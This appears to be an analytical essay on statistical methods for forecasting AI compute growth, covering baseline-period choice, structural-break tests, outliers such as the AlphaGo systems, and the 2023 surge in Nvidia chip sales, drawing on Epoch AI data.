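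Nvidia's shipments are a larger source of uncertainty. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Using Huang's figures instead would shift computing power from older quarters to newer ones.

Scaling each generation to match Huang's totals raises Nvidia's growth since 2024 from 2.7x to 3.3x a year. Growth since 2022 rises only to 3.4x, so the difference between the two periods almost disappears. This correction is probably too large. Huang's numbers are round, and Epoch AI suggests that some of the missing Blackwells could be cheaper, less powerful versions, which would add fewer H100e each. But the calculation shows that the slowdown after 2023 is less certain than the surge before it, since Nvidia's sales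 still grew 5.6x between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023 on the adjusted figures.

### Why installed capacity remembers a surge

Leaving out the surge works well for new capacity. It works less well for installed capacity, whose growth adjusts more slowly. The earlier example of an industry that sells 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units in four years becomes more realistic if the industry starts with an installed stock of 1 unit:

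| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 2 | 2x |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 8 | 4x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 23 | 2.9x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 60.5 | 2.6x |

The formula for the stock's growth factor explains the delay:

growth in stock = 1 + (this year's sales / last year's stock)

In the third year, the industry sells 15 units and adds them to a stock of 8, which is still small relative to sales because the industry had hardly any chips before the surge. As sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the ratio of sales to the previous stock falls towards 1.5, and the stock's annual growth falls towards 2.5x. Each year, the gap between the stock's growth and 2.5x shrinks to less than two-fifths of its previous size.

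The stock also understates the surge while it is happening, because units from earlier years dilute it. A forecaster looking only at installed capacity would see 4x growth in the surge year and then a gradual slowdown, even though the slowdown in purchases was sudden and already over.

A forecaster who measures the stock from the end of year 2 to the end of year 4, leaving out the surge year, finds growth of 2.75x a year. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, extrapolating the 2.75x rate for four more years makes the forecast about 40% too high. It is safer to estimate growth from sales, project the sales, and add each year's sales to the stock.

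Inference capacity followed a similar pattern in 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Li compared all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. The growth rates of 4.6x for agentic inference and 2.6x for 8-bit operations therefore describe installed capacity, without allowing for the time it takes to install the chips. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 alone added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold in the same quarter of 2025.

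So new inference capacity was growing more slowly than the installed total, and iXBT reports that Epoch AI expects growth in the total to slow. Blackwell's arrival had also caused a surge on this measure. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 (the later Blackwell system) handles eight times as much agentic inference per chip as an H200, while the next platform, Vera Rubin, handles only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300.

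A forecaster can also estimate sales from installed capacity. Epoch AI's table adds up to about 12.6 million H100e sold by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6x would bring the total to about 33 million by mid-2026, which implies sales of around 20 million in those four quarters, about 2.2 times the 9 million sold in the previous four. That growth is slower than 2.5x and fits Epoch AI's tentative evidence of a slowdown, although revisions to the database between the two analyses could change the result.

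An older Epoch AI figure is easy to misread for the same reason. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. That is close to the 2.5x since 2024, but the similarity is not evidence that growth has returned to its old rate, because the older figure measures installed capacity, covers only Nvidia and starts well before the surge. It also ends before Blackwell took over from Hopper chips, which still made up 77% of the total.

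### A low year in the spending data

Starting the baseline later gives a lower growth rate for chip sales but a higher one for capital expenditure. One chart shows hyperscaler capex of $97 billion in 2020, $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023 and $416 billion in 2025. Such totals depend on which companies are included and how leased equipment is counted, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The last column extends each growth rate from the 2025 level.

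| Starting year | Yearly growth to 2025 | Projected capex in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34% | $1.3 trillion |
| 2022 | 38% | $1.5 trillion |
| 2023 | 64% | $3.0 trillion |

Moving the start from 2022 to 2023 doubles the forecast, even though spending in the two years differed by only 3%. The increase to 2025 is nearly the same either way, but the later start spreads it over two years instead of three. Choosing 2023 because the AI boom began then leaves out the flat year between 2022 and 2023 and keeps all the growth that followed.

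Fitting a trend to all the years would reduce the effect of a low first year, but with only three or four yearly values, the first one still has a lot of influence.

Epoch AI's own series shows similar growth from the same starting point. According to the title of its February 2026 analysis, hyperscaler capex "has quadrupled since GPT-4's release" in March 2023. If the data end in the third or fourth quarter of 2025, that is growth of 65% to 75% a year, which is close to both Epoch AI's figure of about 70% and the 64% from the chart. A forecaster who adopts the 70% is therefore using a baseline that starts in a low year.

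The choice of period also affects forecasts of computing power. The earlier calculation used 70% growth in spending, which gave 2.2x growth a year in computing power. Using the 38% growth rate from the period starting in 2022 lowers that to 1.8x. Over four years, computing power would grow 24-fold at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second.

Hyperscaler capex was roughly flat from 2022 to 2023, falling by about $5 billion, while Nvidia's computing revenue rose by nearly $28 billion. The Nvidia figure compares its 2023 and 2024 financial years, which correspond closely to calendar 2022 and 2023. The most natural explanation is that the hyperscalers redirected money to AI chips from other servers, buildings and equipment.

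It can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia also sold to other customers. China, for example, accounted for about 19% of its data-centre sales in the relevant period. But hyperscalers held nearly two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by early 2024, so they must have bought a large part of what Nvidia sold in 2023.

Breaking down the growth in Nvidia's sales of computing power shows how unusual the year was:

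growth in computing power = growth in capex × growth in Nvidia's revenue relative to capex × growth in computing power per dollar

For 2023, this gives 0.97 × 3.6 × 1.2, or about 4.1x. Total spending fell by about 3%. Nearly all the growth came from the middle term, the ratio of Nvidia's computing revenue to the hyperscalers' capex, which rose from 7% to 25%. This ratio is only a rough measure of the share of their budgets spent on Nvidia chips, since some of that revenue came from other companies.

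Budgets limit how far the ratio of Nvidia's computing revenue to hyperscaler capex can rise. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2023 implicitly assumes that this ratio will keep more than tripling every year. One more increase of that size would have brought Nvidia's computing revenue to 90% of hyperscaler capex, which includes land and buildings. In the first three quarters of its 2026 financial year (February to October 2025), Nvidia's computing revenue was $111 billion. That is a yearly rate of about $148 billion, or 36% of hyperscaler capex in 2025.

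## Choosing between a long and a short period

Data on training runs go back to 2010 and earlier, while a baseline for chip sales that starts in 2024 had only seven full quarters by late 2025. Lengthening the baseline period usually reduces variance, the error from having too little data, but it risks adding bias, the error from including years when growth differed from the current rate.

### How precision depends on length

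The uncertainty in the slope of a log-linear fit depends on how far the points scatter around the line and how widely they spread out in time. If σ is the standard deviation of the scatter in OOMs, and the points scatter independently, the standard error of the slope is:

SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

For n points spread evenly over T years, the sum of the squared deviations of the dates from their mean is about nT²/12, so the standard error of the fitted growth rate is about 3.5σ / (T√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the points around the trend line. If the number of points per year stays the same, halving the period halves both T and n, which multiplies the standard error by 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Cutting the period to a quarter makes the standard error eight times as large.

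Epoch AI's 2024 estimates show how much the length of the period affects the uncertainty in a growth rate. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch found growth of 4.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the part of that period since February 2022, it found 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The second interval is about nine times as wide in orders of magnitude. Under the formula, it would be 16 times as wide, but the database probably has more models per year for recent years, which narrows the short period's interval.

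Over four years, the long period's interval implies growth of 190-fold to 450-fold. The short period's interval runs from 5-fold to 19,000-fold, which is too wide to be useful for most planning. The similar central estimates, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the trend had held, are weak evidence of that because the short period's interval is also compatible with growth having halved or doubled.

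The formula understates the error when neighbouring points deviate from the line in the same direction. This happens in chip sales, where a new product can raise growth for several quarters in a row. A correlation of 0.5 between the deviations of neighbouring quarters would make the true standard error up to 1.7 times the calculated one.

### An example with a known break

Suppose growth fell from 0.8 to 0.4 OOMs a year (from 6.3x to 2.5x) two years ago. A forecaster estimating the current rate could start the baseline period at that break or earlier.

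Starting the period before the break biases the estimate toward the old growth rate. If a fraction f of the period lies before the break, the old rate gets a weight of 3f² − 2f³ in the fitted slope. With one year before the break and two years after it, f is one third and the old rate gets a weight of 26%, which makes the estimate 0.10 OOMs a year too high on average.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how noisy the data are. The table compares two cases. In the first, eight training runs a year scatter around the line by 0.7 OOMs, a factor of five, which is about the scatter among Epoch AI's frontier models. In the second, there is one chip sales figure each quarter, and the scatter is 0.1 OOMs, or 26%, which is a generous allowance for noise. The typical error is √(bias² + SE²), where SE is the standard error. All figures in the table are in OOMs a year.

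| Start of period | Bias | Typical error, training runs | Typical error, chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the break | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 year before | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 2 years before | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 4 years before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For training runs, starting the baseline one year before the break in the growth trend reduces the error by about a third, even though the forecaster knows that the extra year had a different growth rate. The typical error in a four-year forecast falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 6. Starting four years before the break eliminates this gain. For chip sales, the best baseline starts at the break, and adding one earlier year raises the typical error in a four-year forecast from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.7.

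The longest period would also look the most reliable. A fit to the chip data that starts four years before the break would give growth of about 5.0x a year, with a calculated 90% interval of roughly 4.6x to 5.4x, even though the true current rate is 2.5x.

### Searching for a break

In practice the forecaster doesn't know whether growth changed, or when. A common approach is to fit three kinds of line to the logarithms and compare them. A single exponential has one growth rate throughout. A kinked exponential changes its growth rate at a date τ, with the two parts meeting there. The third kind also allows the level to jump at τ:

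single: log₁₀ X = a + bt

kinked: log₁₀ X = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

with a jump: the kinked line, plus a constant d after τ

More flexible lines always fit past data at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a charge for every parameter. For a least-squares fit with n points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS, it is, up to a constant:

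BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

The line with the lowest BIC is preferred. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 is negligible and one of more than 5 is strong evidence for the line with the lower BIC.

Cross-validation tests prediction more directly. In the ten-fold version, the analyst divides the points into ten groups, fits the line to nine, measures how well it predicts the tenth, and repeats this for each group. The bootstrap measures how much a result depends on the particular points in the sample. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with some points repeated and others missing, reruns the analysis on it, and repeats both steps, usually a thousand times or more.

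Epoch AI used all three methods to look for a break in the training compute of frontier models. It required at least ten models on each side of the break, so that a handful of points could not determine a growth rate, and chose the date with the lowest BIC. The table gives its results with the two AlphaGo systems excluded.

| Line | BIC | Cross-validation error | Growth at end of period | Break date |
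|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x a year | |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x | January 2018 |
| With a jump | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x | August 2018 |

The kinked line has a better BIC than the single line by 21 points, and it did better in all thousand bootstrap samples. The date of the kink is much less certain, with a bootstrap range from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table.) For the line with a jump, the range spans nearly six years.

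The kinked line and the line with a jump have nearly the same BIC, but the choice between them affects forecasts. Over four years, growth of 4.8x a year gives a result about 1.8 times as high as growth of 4.2x a year. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that growth slowed without knowing the new rate very well.

Cross-validation gives much weaker support for a break. The kinked line's error is only 4% lower than the single line's, and the line with a jump has a slightly higher error than both. In Epoch AI's same analysis of Google DeepMind's largest models, adding a jump improved BIC by 34 points but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50, and Epoch AI kept the single line. By that standard, the case for a break at the frontier is weaker than the BIC difference suggests. Epoch AI also said it was not confident in its interpretation.

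Before that analysis, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had found a slowdown using a similar method. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute and compared a straight line with a kinked one. BIC favoured the kinked line by 32 points. Using the Akaike information criterion, a related measure, Lohn estimated a one-in-fifty-million chance that the straight line was better.

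That figure compares only two lines, and a gradual slowdown might fit better than either. Lohn's result doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's, since it uses an earlier version of Epoch AI's data. The way Lohn selected models also makes the result more sensitive to outliers, because one unusually large run raises the threshold for including every later model.

The search for a break can also be inconclusive. In Epoch AI's analysis of all notable models, the single line had the better BIC, although the kinked line did better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. The date of the possible break ranged from November 2013 to October 2023. A break in October 2023 leaves about seven months of data after it, so the 90% interval for recent growth ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year.

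### Why a date chosen from the data needs a stricter test

The Chow test, a standard check for a break since 1960, requires the analyst to name the date beforehand. The analyst fits one line to the whole period, then separate lines before and after the date, and asks whether the separate lines reduce the squared errors by more than chance would. For straight lines, the statistic is:

F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 4)]

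RSS is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums for the two separate lines. A large F means the separate lines fit much better. If the growth rate and level never changed, F would exceed the usual 5% threshold in one test out of twenty.

As Hansen (1992) explains, that threshold is wrong if the analyst picked the date by looking at the data. Someone who scans a chart for the most obvious bend will often find one, even in a series with constant growth. Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at nearby dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

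A forecaster who picks the date of a well-known event may still be choosing it based on the data. Hansen's example is the oil shock of 1974, which economists choose because output slowed afterwards. The same is true of a forecaster who tests for a break in chip sales at the release of ChatGPT, which people treat as a turning point partly because sales jumped a few months later.

A valid alternative is to calculate the statistic for every eligible date, take the largest value, and compare it with a higher threshold. Andrews (1993) worked out the distribution of such statistics in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The ordinary theory doesn't cover them because the break date has no meaning if there was no break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding several breaks at unknown dates.

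Hansen's test excludes explanatory variables that have a trend, because they need different thresholds. This rules out a log-linear growth fit, where the explanatory variable is time. For a series measured at regular intervals, such as quarterly sales, the forecaster can instead test whether the average growth from one quarter to the next changed.

For training runs, the forecaster can also use simulation, generating a thousand artificial series with constant growth and the same dates and scatter as the real data, then searching each for its best break. If the break in the real data improves the fit by more than the best breaks do in 95% of the artificial series, chance is an unlikely explanation. The bootstrap can't replace this check because it draws its samples from the real data, where a break that arose by chance will tend to reappear in the samples.

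### When data from before a break help

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some data from before a break can give a more accurate forecast than discarding it all, as forecasters normally would. The older data bias the forecast but can reduce its variance enough to lower the overall error. They identified three conditions that favour using more of the older data: a small break, few observations since the break, and noise that increased at the break.

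Data on training runs may well have become noisier as developers have published less, which favours a somewhat longer period than one chosen from the break date alone.

Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, give a formula for a simple case, in which the forecaster predicts next quarter's growth from the average of past quarterly growth. Let n₁ be the number of quarters before the break, n₂ the number after it and n their total. Let λ be the change in average growth at the break, divided by the standard deviation of quarterly growth. In units of the noise variance, the mean squared forecast error is:

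1 + λ² × (n₁/n)² + 1/n

The 1 is next quarter's own unpredictable variation, the second term is the squared bias, and the third is the variance of the estimated average. Without the older quarters, the second term disappears and the third becomes 1/n₂. Comparing the two cases shows that the older quarters reduce the error only if:

λ² < 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

The square root of the right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two average growth rates, in the same units as λ. So including the older quarters helps only when the break is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. A break that shows up clearly in a test is usually much larger than that. The condition is easiest to meet when n₁ is small, so adding a little data from just before a break can help when adding many years would not.

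In this model, each quarter's sales build on the last, so a shock to growth permanently changes the level of sales. Halving the period then multiplies the standard error by 1.4, compared with 2.8 when deviations from the trend are temporary. A long period therefore has less of an advantage if surges in sales tend to last.

Calculating the best number of observations to keep from before a break requires knowing when the break happened and how large it was. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 to 200 observations, estimating that number from the data generally gave slightly larger errors than discarding everything before the estimated break, partly because the break dates were poorly estimated. In one simulation with a small break after 25 of 100 observations, the average estimated date was observation 16.

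Large breaks were easier to locate, so in those simulations starting the baseline at the estimated break date improved the forecasts. When the break was small, forecasts that didn't depend on a break date did better.

### Averaging over several periods

Forecasters can avoid depending on a single start date by making the same forecast from several baseline periods, all ending now but starting at different times, and averaging the results. The most recent data fall in every period, so they get the most weight, and older data get progressively less.

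Pesaran and Pick proved that if growth changed once, averaging forecasts from periods of different lengths gives less bias than using the longest period alone. For series of 100 observations, they calculated that averaging was slightly less accurate than using all the data when growth hadn't changed. When growth had changed by as much as the typical fluctuation, averaging reduced the mean squared error by about a third of the noise variance.

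They also compared averaging with estimating the break date and using only the data after it. Averaging was more accurate for breaks up to three-quarters the size of the typical fluctuation, but less accurate when the break was as large as the fluctuation. In a test on weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, averaging had about 3% less error than using data after the last estimated break, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight or nine of the 20 series. Averaging was never significantly better than using all the data. Stock returns are much noisier than AI compute trends, so these results may not apply to them.

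For example, the four fits to Nvidia's sales in the previous section gave growth of 2.7x to 3.3x a year, depending on the starting quarter. Their geometric mean is 3.0x, which gives 77-fold growth over four years.

Averaging the growth rates in OOMs is safer than averaging the projected levels, because the fastest projection dominates an average of levels. For example, growth of 2.5x and 6x a year gives 39-fold and 1,296-fold increases over four years. Those increases average 668-fold, but averaging the rates in OOMs gives 3.9x a year, or 225-fold over the same period. The forecaster should also space the starting dates evenly, since adding extra dates on one side of a surge changes the result.

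The results of Pesaran and Timmermann and of Pesaran and Pick concern forecasts one step ahead and assume that no new break happens in the meantime. That assumption is much stronger for a forecast four years ahead. If frontier training compute really had one break in 14 years, and breaks happen at random, the chance of another within four years is about a quarter. A single event is a poor basis for that estimate, but the risk is large enough that the forecast would be uncertain even if current growth were measured perfectly.

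### How little data the chip series offers

Epoch AI's chip database has 15 complete quarters of data from the first quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. A quarterly series as long as the ones in Pesaran and Pick's calculations would have 100 quarters, or 25 years, of data. Interpolating monthly figures from the quarterly ones wouldn't help, because it adds no information.

Epoch AI's analysis of training runs required at least ten data points on each side of a break. Under that rule, a forecaster could not search for a break in these 15 quarters, because the search requires at least 20. The series will reach 20 quarters at the end of 2026, and the forecaster could then test only for a break in the middle of 2024. A break at the end of 2023 would never qualify, because the database has only eight quarters before that date. To test for a break there, the forecaster would have to find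 older data or accept a smaller minimum.

Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a looser limit of at least two or three observations per parameter. A straight line has two parameters, so it needs at least four to six quarters of data. The seven quarters since the start of 2024 narrowly meet that limit. But their cross-validation method also sets aside the latest observations to compare starting dates, and in their simulations they reserved a quarter of the sample for this.

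For the chip series, that means testing on about four quarters, from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Sales grew much more slowly in those quarters than in 2023, so the test would tend to favour a period that excludes the surge, whether or not another surge is likely.

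## Handling an unusually high or low year

A single unusual year can raise or lower the measured growth rate, depending on where it falls in the baseline period. Suppose one value lies δ OOMs above the trend and all the others are where they would have been anyway. The slope of a log-linear fit then changes by:

change in slope = δ × (tₖ − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

tₖ is the date of the unusual value and t̄ is the average date. The table shows the formula's results for six yearly values, one of which is ten times the trend value (δ = 1).

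| Position of the unusual value | Change in slope (OOMs a year) | Effect on the growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| First year | −0.14 | multiplied by 0.72 |
| Second | −0.09 | 0.82 |
| Third | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Fourth | +0.03 | 1.07 |
| Fifth | +0.09 | 1.22 |
| Last | +0.14 | 1.39 |

An unusually low value has the opposite effect of a high one, so a low first year raises the growth rate, as a high last year does. For example, the low 2023 value raises the growth rate calculated from capex figures that start in that year.

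If the last of six yearly values is ten times too high, the fitted annual growth factor rises by 39%, which alone raises a four-year forecast 3.7-fold. With twelve yearly values, the growth factor rises by only 9%. An outlier of the same size near the middle of the period hardly changes the growth rate, but with six values it still raises the whole fitted line by 47%. This raises the forecast too if the forecaster starts the projection from the line.

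### How two AlphaGo systems changed the trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program from January and October 2017. By the estimates of the time, AlphaGo Master used about 20 times as much training compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master. When OpenAI measured the trend in 2018, AlphaGo Zero was at the end of the period and made the trend steeper. In data from 2010 to May 2024, both systems are near the middle.

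According to the formula, the two systems should then have almost no effect on a single line. The growth rates Epoch AI found for frontier models, with and without them, confirm this. For the kinked line and the line with a jump, the table gives growth after the break.

| Line | With the AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 5.26x a year | 5.30x a year |
| Kinked | 3.33x | 4.17x |
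| With a jump | 4.35x | 4.82x |

The kinked line is more sensitive because its two parts must meet at the break, in January 2018, three months after AlphaGo Zero. High values near the break raise the meeting point, so the line rises faster before it and more slowly after it. Over four years, the higher of the two kinked rates gives a forecast about 2.5 times as large as the lower one.

Including the AlphaGo systems also makes the slowdown look better established. The kinked line's BIC advantage over the single line rises from 21 to 38 points, and the range for the break date shrinks from almost three years to 13 months.

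Epoch AI excluded both systems because they are unlike most modern machine learning. Both learned to play a game through intensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. Epoch AI also objected that these two systems alone distort the whole trend.

The argument about the kind of training is better because a forecaster can check it without looking at the trend. A point's influence on the result is a good reason to examine it, but not to remove it, since the same argument would remove any influential point. A forecaster who excludes systems because they learned games by reinforcement learning should exclude all such systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar also fit that description, but Epoch AI names only the two AlphaGo systems as exclusions.

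The forecaster may not need to exclude any outliers. Epoch AI describes the kinked line as the best fit when the two AlphaGo systems are included, but in its table the line with a jump has a BIC six points better and a slightly lower cross-validation error. Recent growth on that line is about 4.4x a year with both systems included. The 3.3x estimate therefore depends on both keeping the outliers and fitting a line without a jump.

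Before deciding how to handle an unusual year, a forecaster should check that the number is right. If the newer, far lower estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute is correct, the system used about a tenth as much as Google's GNMT did a year earlier and isn't an outlier.

### Level shifts, pulses and lasting changes in growth

The AlphaGo systems were outliers in a series of separate training runs. In a sales series, an unusual year may also affect the years that follow. Suppose an industry that normally grows 2.5x a year grows 6x in one year, which puts sales at 2.4 times the level that normal growth would have produced. The table shows three ways the series could continue.

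| What happened | Growth in the unusual year | Growth in the next year | Growth in the year after that | Total growth over the next four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 6x | 1.04x | 2.5x | 16-fold |
| Level shift | 6x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 39-fold |
| Lasting change in growth | 6x | 6x | 6x | 1,296-fold |

Sales return to their old path after a pulse but stay above it after a level shift. The two look identical until the next year's figures arrive, so a forecaster extrapolating right after a surge can't tell which one it is from the sales data alone.

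For a level shift, the baseline period should start after the jump, while the projection should start from the new, higher level. A line fitted across the jump treats it as continuing growth. If the jump is d OOMs high and comes after a fraction f of a period of T years, a single line fitted to evenly spaced data overstates growth by about:

6 × f × (1 − f) × d / T

This error is largest when the jump comes in the middle of the period, where a single odd value would not affect the growth estimate. A 2.4-fold jump halfway through four years adds 0.14 OOMs a year, so true growth of 2.5x a year appears as 3.5x. If data are scarce, the forecaster can keep the earlier years and fit a line with a jump, provided that the growth rate was the same before and after the jump.

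The baseline period should not start or end in a year with a temporary spike. Such a year can stay in the middle of the period, where it has little effect. Buyers who order early often order less afterwards, so a dip follows the peak. The forecaster should then average the peak and the dip, because removing only the peak would leave the dip to distort the trend.

If a change in growth is lasting, the new baseline period should start at the change, unless there is so little data after it that starting slightly earlier would give a smaller error.

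A robust estimate can make some of these decisions unnecessary. The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. Six yearly values form 15 pairs, and any one value belongs to only five of them. If the other five lie on a straight line, the median gives the right slope no matter how extreme the sixth is. The method does not help with a level shift. When the jump comes halfway through the six years, nine of the 15 pairs straddle it, and the median is almost as far off as the least-squares slope.

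### What regression to the mean predicts

After an extreme year, it is natural to expect a return to normal. The statistical reason is regression to the mean. If chance contributes to each year's growth, an extreme year probably owed some of its growth to chance, and the next year can't be expected to have the same luck. With growth measured in OOMs, the prediction is:

expected growth next year = average + ρ × (this year's growth − average)

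where ρ is the correlation between growth in one year and growth in the next. In the example, a forecaster would expect 2.5x after the 6x year if ρ is 0, and 3.9x if ρ is 0.5.

Regression to the mean is a prediction about growth, but people easily mistake it for one about the level of sales. If sales grow 2.5x after the surge, growth has returned to its mean, but sales remain at 2.4 times their old path. They return to that path only if growth falls below average for a while, and that needs a specific reason, such as customers having bought early. Forecasts that the AI boom would fade needed such a reason.

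Regression to the mean also gives the wrong forecast after a lasting change in growth, because growth no longer returns to the old average. Regression to the mean doesn't apply to the level of installed capacity either, since buyers keep chips running for years after a surge in purchases.

### Classifying the 2023 surge

If the 2023 surge in chip sales had been a pulse, Nvidia's sales would since have moved back towards their earlier path. That path isn't known exactly, and the best available substitute is the long-run growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which Epoch AI put at 2.3x a year since 2019. The table extends that rate from the last quarter of 2022 and compares the result with Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates.

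| Quarter | Earlier path (H100e) | Nvidia's sales (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | 77,000 | 1.0 |
| Q4 2023 | 177,000 | 450,000 | 2.5 |
| Q4 2024 | 408,000 | 1,240,000 | 3.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 760,000 | 2,370,000 | 3.1 |

A level shift fits the surge best. After a pulse, the ratio would have fallen back towards 1, but it rose slightly. Growth did not stay at 6x either, since Epoch AI finds growth of only about 2.5x a year across the industry since 2024. The baseline should therefore start after the surge, and the projection should keep the higher level.

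One reason to doubt this classification is that Nvidia's sales were nearly flat for much of 2022, so some of the 2023 surge may have made up for lost growth. From the second quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2023, sales grew by an average of 3.4x a year. They ended that period only 1.6 times as high as if they had grown 2.5x a year throughout. If the 2.5x path starts two quarters later, they ended 2.3 times above it.

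Epoch AI describes its chip sales data as partial from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023. Those quarters make up nearly all of the data from before the jump, so missing sales in them would make the jump look larger than it was.

The growth rate may also have changed along with the level. Nvidia's growth of 2.3x a year since 2019 includes the surge, so its growth before 2023 was presumably slower than that. Since the start of 2024, its sales have grown about 2.7x a year. A level shift combined with a lasting rise in growth would fit the data about as well as a level shift alone.

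Under either description, the baseline starts after the surge. The forecaster can safely add older sales figures, with a term for the jump, only if the growth rate did not change.

### Buying ahead of export restrictions

Buyers who expect an export ban may stock up before it takes effect, which causes a real rise in sales for a quarter or two and a fall afterwards. Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 are an obvious case to examine. Nvidia designed this heavily downgraded chip for China and sold it from February 2024 until the US government banned its export in April 2025.

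Epoch AI's estimates show H20 sales peaking just before the ban. Nvidia sold about 224,000 H20s in the second quarter of 2024 and 362,000 in the first quarter of 2025, then 153,000 and 17,000 in the next two quarters. But sales would have collapsed after a ban whether or not buyers had stocked up. Sales had also risen gradually, and the last full quarter before the ban had the slowest growth of the four, at 11%.

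In any case, these estimates could hardly have shown a rush to buy H20s before the ban, because Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among its chips partly by judgement and assigns the H20 roughly 13% for the whole time it was on sale. In the quarterly table, H20s account for about 14% of estimated spending on Nvidia's chips in each of the four quarters before the ban. The estimated rise in H20 sales therefore mostly follows the rise in Nvidia's total revenue.

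To show that buyers rushed to purchase accelerators before a ban, a forecaster needs evidence of what they did and why, such as dated orders or statements by Nvidia and its customers. Orders are better evidence than sales because delivery can take months. A rush of orders may not appear in sales until the next quarter, or may never appear if the ban takes effect before delivery.

A pulse in H20 sales would matter to a forecaster who counts chips, but one who works in H100e can ignore it. In the first quarter of 2025, H20s made up 30% of the chips Nvidia sold but 3% of the computing power. Their share of revenue that spring was about 13%. If none of these sales would have happened without the coming ban, and the quarter was the last in a seven-quarter baseline, the growth factor would be about 16% too high in chips, 6% too high in revenue and 1.4% too high in H100e.

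### A period that opens on a record

Forecasters like to start a period at a landmark, which is often an extreme value. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre from August 2024, when xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Colossus 1. It chose that date because the investment boom was starting to produce finished data centres, and because its data probably miss some of the largest sites before 2024. It finds that the record has grown 3.3x a year since then.

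Starting from an unusually high value understates growth because it lowers the slope, but Colossus 1 does not appear to have been far ahead of its time. In Epoch AI's table, the first record-holder is a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e, 14% below the fitted line. Colossus 1 starts with 25,000 H100e and takes the record three weeks later with 100,000, almost exactly on the line.

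Leaving out the early records lowers the growth rate, but would raise it if those records had been unusually high. All nine past records in the table (Epoch AI's description mentions ten) give 3.3x a year. Starting with Colossus 1's first record gives 3.1x, and starting in February 2025 gives 2.8x. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the data. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and opening dates of the data centres, 90% of the simulated growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x.

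A fit that begins in August 2024 can't show whether Colossus 1 was unusual compared with earlier data centres. A forecaster would need reliable figures for the largest data centres of 2022 and 2023 to judge that.

The end of the period is a bigger problem, because a list of records has no entries for the months in which nobody sets one. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 and that no site would be much larger until the second half of 2027. Growth from Colossus 1's first record to that July 2026 record is 3.7x a year. If the record stands until the end of September 2027, growth from the same starting point to that date is only 2.2x a year. Four-year forecasts based on these two rates would differ more than eightfold.

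A forecaster can avoid this by recording the size of the largest data centre at regular intervals, such as every quarter, even if it hasn't changed. For example, a November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page still describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest, so a list of only record-setting data centres would have had no new entry for several months.

### Deciding that a year is anomalous

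A forecaster can exclude whichever year contradicts the growth they expect, by dismissing 2023 as unusually high or 2022 as unusually low. To prevent this, the forecaster should set the rule for excluding years before calculating any forecast, and apply it equally to high and low values.

A statistical rule needs care because an outlier pulls the fitted line towards itself. With six yearly values, a last value that is ten times the true trend is only three times the line fitted to all six. In the third or fourth year, the same outlier would be more than six times the fitted line. Outliers at the ends of the period are the hardest to see, and they also distort the line most. Fitting the line to the other years and measuring the suspect year's distance from it avoids this problem. The rule might count a year as anomalous if that distance is more than three times the typical scatter, although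 a few years give only a rough estimate of the scatter.

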